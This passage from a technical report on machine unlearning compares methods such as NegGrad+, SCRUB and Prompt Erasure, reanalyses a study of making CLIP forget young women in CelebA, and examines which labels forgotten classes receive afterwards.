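For "user privacy", the researchers trained an attacker to distinguish forgotten images from unseen images of the same class. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. After ResNet-18 forgot a whole CIFAR-10 class, the attacker was right 69.6% of the time with NegGrad+ and 52.2% with SCRUB. After it forgot 100 images, the attacker was right 66.7% of the time with NegGrad+ and 78.0% with SCRUB, compared with 65.3% for the original model. SCRUB had therefore made the forgotten images easier to identify than they were before unlearning. Rewinding is meant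 to prevent this, and SCRUB+R lowered the attacker's accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 54.0% for retraining.

A stronger attack compared each image's score with its scores in many models that had either forgotten it or never seen it. SCRUB+R resisted this attack best, and NegGrad+ also did well. The results favoured SCRUB overall, but the tests used small images and settings that its developers had tuned for each task.

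### How the methods have held up

Researchers still use both methods as baselines. For example, *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) audits SCRUB and a combination of gradient ascent and descent on language models. SCRUB has performed worse in later tests than in the original ones, and the later tests have confirmed that both methods are hard to control.

Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, tested unlearning with a small retain set. Their method, OrthoGrad, removes the components of the forget gradient g_f that lie along the gradients of the retained examples in the batch, so g_f · g_r is zero for each example's gradient g_r.

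They stopped class unlearning when accuracy on the forgotten class fell below 1%. For randomly chosen images, the target was the original model's test accuracy. If a method did not reach its target within a set number of epochs, they reported its last result. The table shows accuracy on the forget set, averaged over three classes or three random seeds. ViT is a vision transformer, a different type of network from ResNet-18.

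| Forget set and network | Original | Target | NegGrad+ | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class, ResNet-18 | 91.8% | below 1% | 28.9% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet class, ViT | 98.1% | below 1% | 0.05% | 45.8% |
| 5,000 ImageNet images, ResNet-18 | 79.0% | 69.8% | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| 5,000 ImageNet images, ViT | 94.3% | 81.1% | 78.8% | 94.5% |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 | 96.1% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 40.2% |

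Switching from ResNet-18 to ViT reversed the ranking for class unlearning. SCRUB had almost no effect on random ImageNet images with either network, but on CIFAR-10 it made the model forget so much that test accuracy fell from 82.0% to 38.6%. Results also varied widely between classes. SCRUB's 45.8% on ViT, for example, has a standard deviation of 37.8 across the three classes.

The same researchers tried to make a speech recognition model stop transcribing one speaker. The model originally got 11% of words wrong on other people's speech. This error rate rose to 86% after NegGrad+ and 100% after SCRUB, but only to 14% after OrthoGrad. The researchers suggest that NegGrad+ and SCRUB did badly because neither accounts for conflicts between the forget and retain gradients.

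These experiments were designed to suit OrthoGrad. The ImageNet retain set had 10,000 images, less than 1% of the training data, whereas NegGrad+ and SCRUB were developed with the full retain set. The results therefore probably overstate the instability that a developer with all the data would face. However, the 2023 experiments used full retain sets, and their results also varied widely across datasets, networks and runs.

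Careful tuning can help. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports a grid search for each unlearning task to bring the methods close to the accuracy of a retrained model. The search covers learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of steps and, for NegGrad+, the mixing weight, with 432 possible combinations per method. The paper notes that adapting the settings to each forget set may be difficult in practice. The search also needs a retrained model as its target, and someone who already has one doesn't need approximate unlearning, except in research.

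Even when accuracy looks right, the model may represent the forgotten data differently from a retrained one. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) examined the internal vectors that networks produce just before their final layer. They measured each forgotten record's similarity to the nearest retained record, then ranked that similarity among the same measurements for retained records. If forgotten records are typically as similar to their nearest retained record as retained records are, their average rank should be about 0.50.

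In ResNet-18 models trained on three image datasets, the rank was close to 0.50 before unlearning. It fell to between 0.03 and 0.16 after NegGrad+, and to between 0.11 and 0.37 after SCRUB. Both methods pushed the forgotten images unusually far from the rest. In a smaller network, most methods left the rank near 0.50. Cosma and Finke did not tune the settings for each network, so their results don't show whether tuning would prevent the displacement. They also say that deletion by demographic group has yet to be tested.

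### Recovering a forgotten class

A classifier can stop predicting a class while its earlier layers still separate that class from the others. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested for this without using real images to restore the class. They generated random vectors as inputs to the final layer and recorded which class the unlearned model assigned to each. They kept the labels of the most confident predictions and relabelled the least confident ones as the forgotten class. They then retrained only the final layer on these vectors.

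If the forgotten class still forms a distinct cluster, this small change may be enough for the model to recognise it again. But a model that never saw the class may also have learned features that help to recognise it. The retrained reference is therefore essential here. After unlearning, average accuracy on the forgotten class was no higher than 1.2% for either method. After relearning, ResNet-18 recognised the following average shares of real test images from the class:

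| Dataset | Original model | Retrained, then relearned | NegGrad+, then relearned | SCRUB, then relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 32.7% | 23.1% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | 46.7% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 70.2% | 39.4% | 30.6% | 35.8% |

On CIFAR-10, SCRUB left the class about as recoverable as retraining did. On CIFAR-100, the recovered accuracy after SCRUB was within five points of the original and 28 points above the retrained model's. This suggests that SCRUB had mostly changed how the final layer used the features, much as Prompt Erasure changes CLIP's predictions but not its image encoder. A gradient-based method therefore doesn't necessarily remove more of what a model has learned than a gradient-free one.

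This test shows no excess recovery on TinyImageNet, but failing to recover a class with one technique is weak evidence that the class is gone. In a different attack, the researchers used five real images of the forgotten class to restore it, and accuracy reached 59.2% after SCRUB and 37.0% after NegGrad+, compared with 4.2% for the retrained model.

The study also found that removing one class from CIFAR-100 with SCRUB lowered average accuracy on the other classes from 80.0% to 71.1%, while removing five classes at once left it at 80.1%. Removing more classes would not normally do less harm, so the difference probably reflects the training settings or the choice of classes.

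### Comparing fairness at equal forgetting

If two methods forget different amounts, a difference in their side effects may have nothing to do with how they work. Suppose that methods A and B both cost old women one percentage point of accuracy for every ten points of accuracy that the model loses on young women, the group it should forget:

| | Accuracy on young women | Accuracy on old women |
|---|---|---|
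| Original model | 80% | 80% |
| Method A, standard settings | 0% | 72% |
| Method B, standard settings | 60% | 78% |
| Method B, more forget steps | 0% | 72% |

At standard settings, B does a quarter of the harm because it does only a quarter of the forgetting, and the difference disappears once both methods forget equally. Shamsian and colleagues' results show that such gaps in forgetting are realistic. On ViT, their SCRUB model still recognised almost half of the forgotten images, while their NegGrad+ model recognised practically none.

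The same problem affects comparisons with gradient-free methods. Prompt Erasure has no strength setting and reduces CLIP's accuracy on young women to zero, so a fair comparison would need NegGrad+ and SCRUB runs that also reach zero. For deleting individual photographs, the target would be the retrained model's accuracy on those photographs.

It is not always possible to stop each run at the target. In Shamsian and colleagues' speech experiments, the error on the forgotten speaker jumped late in training and could pass any reasonable threshold in a single step. It is more reliable to run each method at several strengths and plot the change in each retained group's accuracy against the amount forgotten. At the same level of forgetting, the method with the lower curve does more harm to that group, and if the curves coincide, the choice of method makes no difference to it.

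The developer's tuning rule can also affect the result. As with Kodge and colleagues' search, a rule based on average accuracy can hide losses in a small group. Researchers should therefore choose the rule before looking at the results for each group, and apply it to every method.

Each comparison also needs several runs, examined one by one. *Deletion You Can Check* tests each of three training seeds separately and doesn't use the average to decide whether a method passed. In the 2023 experiment where two NegGrad+ runs forgot nothing and the third forgot 38%, the average of 12.7% didn't represent any of the runs. Averaging changes in group accuracy over those runs would be equally misleading.

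## What happened when CLIP was made to forget young women?

In April 2026, Haruna and colleagues reported that deleting "young woman" from CLIP's possible answers raised its accuracy on old women by up to 71 percentage points. They concluded that unlearning moves bias to other groups, mainly along gender lines, rather than removing it. Their figures are consistent with one another, but most of the change occurred simply because the original model had labelled most old women as young women.

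### The experiment

The photographs came from the official test split of CelebA, which marks each picture as true or false for "Young" and for "Male". Combining the two marks gives four groups:

| Group | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Young women | 10,331 | 52% |
| Young men | 4,783 | 24% |
| Old women | 1,916 | 10% |
| Old men | 2,932 | 15% |

"Old" only means that CelebA does not mark the person as young, so these groups can include people in middle age.

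The researchers tested three released versions of CLIP (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) without further training. They chose young women as the group to forget because it was the largest group and the one every version recognised best, with at least 97% accuracy. They applied the three edits separately. Prompt Erasure deletes the "young woman" vector, Prompt Reweighting shares it among the other labels, and Refusal Vector projects one direction out of both images and labels.

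They report accuracy on young women, where lower means better forgetting, and the average accuracy on the three retained groups, with each group counting equally. Their "demographic parity gap", which is really a gap in accuracy, covers all four groups. They also introduce a redistribution score, the average size of the change in accuracy over the retained groups, ignoring whether each change is a gain or a loss. For Prompt Erasure on ViT-B/32, the score is

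(0.88 + 71.19 + 0.03) / 3 = 24.03.

They count any change of more than two points in a retained group as redistribution. These are the main results, in percentages and percentage points:

| Model and edit | Young women | Retained average | Accuracy gap | Redistribution score | Change, young men | Change, old women | Change, old men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ViT-B/32**, original | 98.76 | 54.54 | 72.98 | | | | |
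| Prompt Erasure | 0.00 | 78.57 | 96.97 | 24.03 | +0.88 | +71.19 | +0.03 |
| Prompt Reweighting | 0.00 | 82.75 | 95.77 | 37.62 | −14.11 | +69.99 | +28.75 |
| Refusal Vector | 64.30 | 33.14 | 53.35 | 21.47 | −29.86 | +0.10 | −34.45 |
| **ViT-L/14**, original | 97.28 | 59.70 | 60.75 | | | | |
| Prompt Erasure | 0.00 | 80.27 | 97.65 | 20.57 | +0.61 | +61.12 | 0.00 |
| Prompt Reweighting | 0.00 | 79.82 | 96.14 | 32.78 | −18.98 | +59.60 | +19.75 |
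| Refusal Vector | 71.01 | 38.43 | 52.08 | 31.71 | −38.51 | +15.66 | −40.96 |
| **ViT-B/16**, original | 97.22 | 57.08 | 66.90 | | | | |
| Prompt Erasure | 0.00 | 79.26 | 96.14 | 22.18 | +0.73 | +65.81 | 0.00 |
| Prompt Reweighting | 0.00 | 77.39 | 90.08 | 37.58 | −25.90 | +59.76 | +27.08 |
| Refusal Vector | 68.35 | 36.52 | 51.91 | 23.55 | −28.37 | +4.49 | −37.79 |

The researchers argue that when CLIP can no longer predict "young woman", its predictions shift to the nearest remaining group, which is old women. They averaged the image vectors of each group in ViT-B/32 and found a cosine similarity of 0.945 between young and old women, but only 0.885 between young women and young men. The two groups of men were also closer to each other (0.935) than old men were to old women (0.878). The researchers conclude that the geometry of these vectors makes perfect forgetting by projection impossible,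 and that no method can forget completely while treating the other groups fairly.

### Recovering each group's accuracy

The table gives changes for the retained groups but not their starting accuracies, which are needed to interpret those changes. For ViT-B/32, the starting accuracies can be worked out as follows.

After Prompt Erasure, accuracy on young women is zero, so the gap of 96.97 equals the highest accuracy among the other groups. Old women gained 71.19 points, so they cannot have started above

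96.97 − 71.19 = 25.78.

In the original model, young women had the highest accuracy and the gap was 72.98, so the lowest accuracy was

98.76 − 72.98 = 25.78.

Old women were therefore the lowest group, at 25.78%. The three retained groups averaged 54.54%, so young men and old men together averaged 68.92%.

Refusal Vector supplies the missing piece. Young women were still highest at 64.30%, and the gap was 53.35, so the lowest group was at 10.95%. This group must be old men. If it were young men, old men would have started at 97.03%, and the 28.75 points they gained from Prompt Reweighting would have taken them above 100%. The original accuracies are therefore

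old men: 10.95 + 34.45 = 45.40

young men: 137.84 − 45.40 = 92.44.

Adding the reported changes gives the accuracies after each edit:

| Group | Original | Prompt Erasure | Prompt Reweighting | Refusal Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 98.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 64.30 |
| Young men | 92.44 | 93.32 | 78.33 | 62.58 |
| Old women | 25.78 | 96.97 | 95.77 | 25.88 |
| Old men | 45.40 | 45.43 | 74.15 | 10.95 |
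| Gap among retained groups | 66.66 | 51.54 | 21.62 | 51.63 |

The retained groups' averages match the published ones for all three edits. For ViT-L/14, the same arithmetic gives accuracies before unlearning of 82.68% for young men, 36.53% for old women and 59.89% for old men. For ViT-B/16, it gives 86.69%, 30.32% and 54.23% for the same groups. All three models were therefore already poor at recognising old people, and worst at recognising old women.

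### Why accuracy on old women rose

Prompt Erasure changes the label only for images that CLIP had labelled "young woman". The 71.19-point gain must therefore come from 1,364 photographs of old women that CLIP had labelled "young woman", with "old woman" as the second-highest-scoring label. Removing the "young woman" label corrected these errors without transferring anything from young women's photographs to old women's.

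After the deletion, "old woman" is the only label left for women, so CLIP only has to distinguish an old woman from a man to label her correctly. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that zero-shot CLIP identified women's gender correctly 97.0% of the time on average on FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by age, gender and race. After Prompt Erasure, the three models' accuracies on old women were 96.97%, 97.65% and 96.13%. Because these accuracies are so similar, the differences in the models' gains mostly reflect their accuracies before the deletion.

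Starting accuracy also explains much of the contrast between old women and young men, which the researchers treat as evidence that gender matters more than age. Young men started at 92.44%, so their accuracy could rise by at most 7.56 points, while old women's could rise by up to 74.22.

The result for old men is better evidence. CLIP mislabelled more than half of them, yet Prompt Erasure corrected only one of 2,932 photographs. If CLIP had often mistaken old men for young women, with "old man" as its second choice, Prompt Erasure would have corrected many more. CLIP probably made most of its mistakes by labelling old men as young men. If so, deleting "young man" instead of "young woman" would raise accuracy on old men in the same way.

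### What happened to the young women?

About 10,200 photographs of young women lost their correct label. The experiment was supposed to show which labels they received instead, but accuracy on old women can't show this because it is measured on different photographs. The direct evidence is one example face that CLIP relabelled as an old woman. A table counting the new labels for all the young women would answer the question, but the study doesn't include one.

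"Old woman" is still the likeliest new label for most of them, because CLIP rarely confuses women with men. This would have a cost that accuracy on old women does not reflect. If all 10,331 young women received the label "old woman", only about 15% of the women with that label would actually be old:

1,858 / (1,858 + 10,331) = 0.15.

CLIP would now label almost every old woman correctly, but only because it labels every woman as old. The share of photographs labelled correctly across all four groups falls from about 82% to 38%, because the forgotten group makes up half the test set. The average over the retained groups doesn't show this drop and instead rises from 54.54% to 78.57%.

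A fairness audit therefore needs to count how often each group gets the right label and also how often each label is wrong, which matters just as much to a person whom CLIP labels "old woman".

### Why CLIP called old women young

One likely reason is the wording of the labels. CelebA records whether someone is young, but the classifier had to assign either "a photo of a young woman" or "a photo of an old woman". Neither phrase fits a woman of 45 well, and CLIP may classify her as young even though CelebA counts her as old. A label such as "middle-aged woman" might have changed the starting accuracies considerably.

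CLIP is known to be sensitive to the choice of labels. In one test, its developers gave it labels for race and gender, and offensive ones for crime and animals. It put 35.0% of children aged three to nine into the crime or animal categories. Adding the label "child" reduced this to 4.3%, while the figures for adults hardly changed. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) conclude that the choice of classes can determine which biases appear. Adding a label draws images away from the other labels, while Prompt Erasure removes a label and moves its images to those that remain. Both can greatly change a group's results without changing what CLIP has learned.

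Noise in CelebA's age labels may also contribute. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently annotate 1,000 of its images. They disagreed about "Young" for 169 images but about "Male" for only 23. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, and the dataset's own labels for "Young" differed in 190 of these pairs, compared with 12 for "Male". Such errors could make CLIP look worse at judging age than it is. But these disagreement rates for "Young", about 17% and 4%, are far below the 71% of old women that CLIP labelled as young, so noise is unlikely to be the main cause.

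CLIP may associate women with youth because of its training data. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia and IMDb, and found that women were shown as younger than men across occupations and social roles. The US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work. CLIP was trained on pictures and captions from the internet, so a similar pattern in its training data could explain why it did worse on old women than on old men. No one has tested this explanation for these three models.

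### Two misleading fairness scores

The accuracy gap includes the forgotten group, so when forgetting succeeds and that group scores zero, the gap equals the highest accuracy among the other groups. An edit that forgot young women completely and labelled everyone else perfectly would get the worst possible gap, 100 points. After Prompt Erasure, the gap rose from 72.98 to 96.97 points, but among the retained groups alone it fell from 66.66 to 51.54.

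Prompt Reweighting narrowed it much further, to 21.62 points, but has the worst redistribution score, 37.62. The score treats a gain of 70 points for old women as though it were a loss of 70 points. Averaging only the losses over the three retained groups nearly reverses the ranking:

| ViT-B/32 | Redistribution score | Losses only |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Erasure | 24.03 | 0.00 |
| Prompt Reweighting | 37.62 | 4.70 |
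| Refusal Vector | 21.47 | 21.44 |

Prompt Reweighting lowered accuracy on young men by 14.11 points, or about 675 photographs, and corrected about 843 photographs of old men. One explanation that fits both changes is that the edit made CLIP more likely to label any man old. The "young man" vector probably resembles the "young woman" vector more than the "old man" vector does, so it would receive a larger share of the deleted vector and become a worse match for photographs of men.

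Ignoring gains would also be wrong, because the gain for old women probably came with thousands of young women wrongly labelled as old. The redistribution score measures how much the accuracies changed, which is useful as a warning to look more closely, but it can't show who is better or worse off.

### What Refusal Vector did to old men

On ViT-B/32, Refusal Vector had the lowest redistribution score and the smallest accuracy gap. Haruna and colleagues write in their abstract that it reduces redistribution, and they recommend it when fairness is the main goal. But of the three edits, it harmed the retained groups most.

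Accuracy on old men fell from 45.40% to 10.95%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four labels. The model lost three-quarters of its correct labels for old men, about a third for young men, and none for old women. These uneven losses contradict the researchers' claim that the edit degrades all groups uniformly. Accuracy on old men fell almost as low on the other models, to 18.93% on ViT-L/14 and 16.44% on ViT-B/16.

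The accuracy gap shrank because accuracy for young women, the best-recognised group in the original model, fell by 34.46 points. The lowest group accuracy also fell, but by less, from 25.78% for old women to 10.95% for old men. Shrinking the gap this way helps no group, which is a reason to report the lowest accuracy alongside it.

Refusal Vector's low redistribution score on ViT-B/32 didn't recur on the other models, where it scored worse than Prompt Erasure. It also caused much less forgetting. On ViT-B/32, the model still recognised 64.30% of young women after this edit and none after the others, so even there the scores don't compare the edits at equal levels of forgetting.

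### Does gender matter more than age in CLIP?

The reported similarities support the claim that CLIP's image vectors differ more by gender than by age. They correspond to an angle of 19° between the average vectors of young and old women, and 28° between those of young women and young men.

The raw cosines can mislead because CLIP's image vectors all share a large common component. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that the image vectors of ViT-B/32 are centred far from zero, which makes even unrelated images look alike by cosine similarity. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although they point in opposite directions once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted. Values around 0.9 are therefore not evidence that two groups are hard to tell apart. The order of the similarities is more informative. If the four average vectors have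 similar lengths, pairs with higher cosines are also closer together, and subtracting a shared component doesn't change the distances.

Other evidence also suggests that gender has more influence than age on CLIP's predictions. On FairFace, zero-shot CLIP identified gender with 95.9% accuracy for white people and 97.2% for everyone else, but age with only 57.1% and 54.3%. Part of this difference arises because the age test has nine categories and the gender test has two. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) tested professions rather than faces, examining how ViT-L/14 recognised 42 professions in 25,416 photographs. It found significant differences by gender for 19 professions and by age for seven.

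The inference from this geometry to the new labels is weaker, because CLIP chooses a label by comparing an image with text vectors, while the reported similarities compare images with other images. Levi and Gilboa found that image and text vectors occupy entirely separate regions, so being close to old women's photographs does not guarantee a high score for the phrase "a photo of an old woman". The average score of young women's photographs for each remaining label would predict the new labels better.

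The researchers also attribute the geometry to CLIP's training data because the results look similar in all three models. But OpenAI trained all three on the same data with the same objective, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the objective. The similarity values are for ViT-B/32 only.

### Is perfect forgetting impossible?

According to the study's introduction, a geometric proof shows that projection cannot forget perfectly when the average vectors of the forgotten and retained images are nearly parallel, and this sets a minimum accuracy on the forgotten group "for any linear erasure method". The later analysis is worded more cautiously and contains no proof. It relies on the cosine of 0.929 between the two averages and on the theorem in *LEACE*, which doesn't require the averages to be perpendicular.

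An example shows that no such minimum exists. Suppose we reflect every image vector across the hyperplane perpendicular to the direction from the "old woman" text vector to the "young woman" text vector. The two text vectors have the same length, so this swaps each image's scores for the two labels. Every photograph that CLIP had labelled "young woman" now scores higher for "old woman" than for "young woman", so it can't keep its old label. Only the 1.24% of young women whom CLIP had originally mislabelled could now be labelled "young woman".

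This edit is linear and works at any angle between the average image vectors. It would protect privacy poorly, because a second reflection undoes it, but it reduces accuracy on young women to at most 1.24%, compared with 64.30% for Refusal Vector. The experiment established only that projecting out this one direction left most young women with their old label in all three models.

### Must better forgetting cause more harm?

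In Haruna and colleagues' table, more complete forgetting does not always come with more redistribution, which contradicts the fundamental trade-off they describe "across all methods and model scales". On ViT-L/14, Prompt Erasure made the model forget young women completely, with a redistribution score of 20.57. With Refusal Vector, the model still recognised 71.01% of them, yet the score was higher, at 31.71. The two methods rank in the same order on ViT-B/16.

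Their other evidence is the test of Refusal Vector at ten strengths. If the strength applies to both images and labels, it follows from the arithmetic of the edit that forgetting weakens beyond a strength of 1. The test shows that forgetting and redistribution increased together as Refusal Vector approached full strength, but it can't show that every other edit must behave the same way.

The trade-off also depends on counting accuracy gains as harm. Prompt Erasure did not lower accuracy for any retained group and narrowed the gap between them, so it achieved both goals by those measures. The real harm is to the young women, who must receive a wrong label because the correct one no longer exists. Any method that removes a label but still requires one for everyone will cause this harm, however it arranges its vectors.

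### What should the edited model be compared with?

If forgetting young women means removing that label as a possible answer, the natural reference is a classifier that only ever had the other three labels. Prompt Erasure gives the same answers as that classifier whenever at least one remaining score is positive, so by this standard it has no side effects. On ViT-B/32, the retained groups' accuracies differ from that classifier's by an average of 15 points after Prompt Reweighting and 45 points after Refusal Vector.

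If forgetting means removing the influence of young women's photographs, the model to compare against is a CLIP trained without them. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls retraining CLIP impractical because it is expensive and outside researchers can't access the data. The lack of a retrained model is therefore understandable, but it leaves the central question open. A retrained CLIP might also label young women as old women, since retrained models often favour the nearest remaining class. It might represent old women differently too, because it would have seen fewer pictures of women.

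The researchers acknowledge that they used one dataset, one forgotten group and only two categories each for age and gender. If they had used Prompt Erasure to delete "old woman" instead, accuracy on young women could have risen by at most 1.24 points, so no group of women would have had a gain similar to the 71 points in the main result. A gain that large depends on deleting a label that CLIP had been giving to many people outside the forgotten group.

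They also note that they tested no gradient-based methods. Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP by gradient ascent, but on animals rather than people. They made one version forget marmosets, and its accuracy on three other kinds of monkey fell from 54.7% to 0.9%. Across all of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 32.2%. In this experiment, all the monkeys shared the text label "monkey", so training CLIP to stop matching marmosets with that word could easily damage its recognition of the others. Young and old women have separate labels, so the effect on them might be smaller. But the result shows that gradient ascent can lower CLIP's accuracy on a retained group, which Prompt Erasure did not do.

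## Which labels do forgotten people or objects receive afterwards?

Haruna and colleagues did not count the new labels that CLIP gave young women. Studies of ordinary image classifiers have looked at relabelling more closely, though mostly for digits, animals and vehicles. They found that a model retrained without a category usually gives that category's images the label of the closest remaining one. In the most direct comparison of unlearning methods, a gradient-free edit matched this behaviour better than gradient ascent or SCRUB did, but plain fine-tuning, which uses gradients, matched it better still.

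### How retrained models label a missing category

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without pictures of cars. The network labelled most cars as trucks. They repeated the experiment for each of the ten categories, and each time the network assigned most of the missing category's images to one or a few similar categories.

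Kodge and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG11, an older type of network. After retraining without cats, it labelled many cats as dogs. After their gradient-free edit, the original network also labelled most cats as dogs, the category it had most often confused with cats before the edit.

A likely reason is that a network trained without cars still learns that wheels and windscreens are signs of a truck, because among the nine remaining categories they usually are, and it never has to learn what distinguishes a truck from a car. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' plots of the networks' internal vectors fit this explanation. Cars and trucks form separate clusters in the original network, but the cars merge into the trucks' cluster in the retrained one. Similarly, beavers merged with shrews in a network trained on the other 99 categories of CIFAR-100.

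An unlearning method that aims to match retraining should therefore make the model label most cars as trucks. If the method spreads them over other labels, or leaves them looking unlike anything else, it reveals that the model was once trained on cars.

### The nearest-class test

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turned this idea into a test. It uses logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. For cars, it works as follows:

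1. Take a model retrained without cars and record its "truck" logit for test images of the nine remaining categories.
2. Fit a simple classifier that separates trucks from the other images using only this number. In effect, this sets a cut-off.
3. Apply the classifier to test images of cars. The result is the share of cars that it accepts as trucks.
4. Do the same for "ship", "dog" and every other remaining category. The category with the highest average share over three retrained models is the nearest neighbour.
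5. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for the unlearned model, using the nearest neighbour and a new classifier fitted to that model's own logits.

A good unlearning method should produce about the same share as retraining. These are the results for ResNet-18, in percentages. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. "Singular-value editing" is Kodge and colleagues' method.

| Forgotten category and neighbour | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Singular-value editing | Gradient ascent | SCRUB |
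|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 to 3 | 74.6 | 58.7 | 49.6 | 19.3 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, car to truck | 90.1 | 76.7 | 52.2 | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-100, beaver to shrew | 74.9 | 56.8 | 39.2 | 14.4 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, average over all ten categories | 95.3 | 84.8 | 67.2 | 28.2 | 10.2 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row and in a different network, VGG19. The order also stayed the same when the researchers simulated an attacker without access to the training data by training the original model on half of CIFAR-10 and the attacker's single comparison model on the other half. In that test, singular-value editing scored 47.9% and SCRUB 9.4%, compared with 83.1% for retraining.

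Singular-value editing and SCRUB both reduced accuracy on the forgotten category to zero, averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 categories, so unequal forgetting does not explain the gap between them. Fine-tuning also reduced it to zero, while gradient ascent left it at 14%.

However, the results in the table seem to depend more on a method's training objective than on whether it uses gradients. Fine-tuning, which trains the model only on the retain set, came closest to the retrained model. Gradient ascent and SCRUB push the model away from its old answers on the forgotten images, but their forget losses don't specify which label those images should receive instead.

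The comparison does not include NegGrad+, which mixes gradient ascent and fine-tuning. It might score anywhere between those methods' scores of 17% and 77% on cars, depending on its settings. It could also fall outside that range because the two kinds of training interact.

The test also appears in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation, so the two works do not provide independent evidence.

### A low score does not mean a different label

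The test compares a car's "truck" logit with those of real trucks, but the car's label depends on how that logit compares with its other logits, so SCRUB's 9.7% result can't be read as the share of cars it labelled as trucks.

Suppose the "truck" logit is typically 10 for trucks and 0 for other images, and the cut-off is 5. After unlearning, a car has logits of 3 for "truck", 1 for "ship" and −4 for "car". The model labels it a truck, but the test rejects it because 3 is below the cut-off. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues counted the labels that retrained models gave to forgotten images, but published no such counts for gradient ascent or SCRUB.

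An older experiment shows how large this discrepancy can be. In *Machine Unlearning*, Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) made small networks forget CIFAR-10's airplanes by deleting the "airplane" output. They then trained an attacker to distinguish these networks from retrained ones by their logits for pictures of airplanes. The attacker scored 0.609 on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means always being right.

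Another version, called normalisation, adjusts the remaining logits after the deletion. The attacker's score fell to 0.146, but no image changed its label. Under its formula, normalisation adds the same amount to all nine of an image's remaining logits, so their order and the resulting probabilities stay the same. The attacker had therefore mostly detected the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect the labels.

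A similar shift could explain part of SCRUB's low score in the nearest-class test, but we can't tell how much without a count of the labels.

Baumhauer and colleagues also ran their experiment on photographs of 40 people, with each person as a separate category, and made the networks forget four of them. Normalisation reduced the attacker's score less here, from 0.467 to 0.381, so more of the difference may have come from how the networks ranked the remaining people. The researchers did not report which labels the networks then gave the four forgotten people.

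Another attack gives a different ranking of the methods. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained an attacker on outputs from several unlearned and retrained models to classify which kind of model had produced a given prediction. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the attacker did no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 71.9% for SCRUB, 72.6% for fine-tuning, 79.3% for singular-value editing and 84.5% for gradient ascent. By this measure, SCRUB resembles retraining more closely than singular-value editing does. The nearest-class test examines only one logit, so a method can fail it and still do comparatively well on a test that uses other features of the output.

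### How gradient steps change the other labels

The explanation below is this report's own, and no experiment has tested it directly. It starts with a single image and assumes that training can change the image's logits freely.

If p_k is the model's probability for label k, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on that label's logit is

p_k − 1 if k is the correct label, and p_k otherwise.

Gradient ascent moves each logit in the direction of this gradient. It therefore lowers the correct label's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to the probability that label already has. The table shows the effect on a picture of a car, with a learning rate of 1:

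| | Car | Truck | Ship | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Change in logit at the first step | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Probability after five steps | 12% | 81% | 6% | 1% |
| Probability after deleting "car" instead | 0% | 75% | 20% | 5% |

"Truck" starts ahead of "ship" and gains more at each step, so its lead grows. After five steps, it has about 92% of the probability not assigned to "car", compared with 75% if we delete the "car" label. On this account, gradient ascent should favour the nearest neighbour more strongly than deletion does.

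This is compatible with gradient ascent's score of 17.1% for cars, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose a confident model gives a car a logit of 10 for "car" and 0 for "truck", and gives a truck the reverse. Gradient ascent lowers the car's "car" logit about as fast as it raises its "truck" logit, so they meet near 5. If training stops soon afterwards, the model labels the car a truck, but the car's "truck" logit is only about half that of a real truck, so the nearest-class test might well reject it.

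### What SCRUB does at the start

SCRUB's forget loss has a different gradient. If the original model (the teacher) gives label k the probability p_k and the student gives it q_k, a forget step changes the student's logit for k in proportion to

q_k − p_k.

The student starts as a copy of the teacher, so all these differences are zero and the forget loss doesn't favour any label. Something else has to create the first difference, such as weight decay (a routine shrinking of the weights) or a layer that behaves differently during training. The forget loss then amplifies that difference.

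Suppose a small disturbance moves the student's probabilities for the car from 80%, 15%, 4% and 1% to 78%, 14%, 7% and 1%. The next forget step changes the four logits in proportion to the differences, which are −0.02, −0.01, +0.03 and 0. This raises the logit for "ship" and lowers the one for "truck", although trucks look more like cars than ships do.

This sensitivity matters most early on. If the teacher was almost certain that the image showed a car, p_k is close to zero for every other label. So once the student has lost much of its confidence in "car", the step is nearly the same as in gradient ascent, and the leading alternative gains fastest. SCRUB may therefore assign many images to the nearest neighbour and some to whichever label happened to get ahead first.

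### Shared weights and training on the retain set

In a real network, changing one image's logits also changes those of other images. In the final layer, a gradient ascent step on a car with features h changes another image's "truck" logit by

ε × p_truck × (h · h′),

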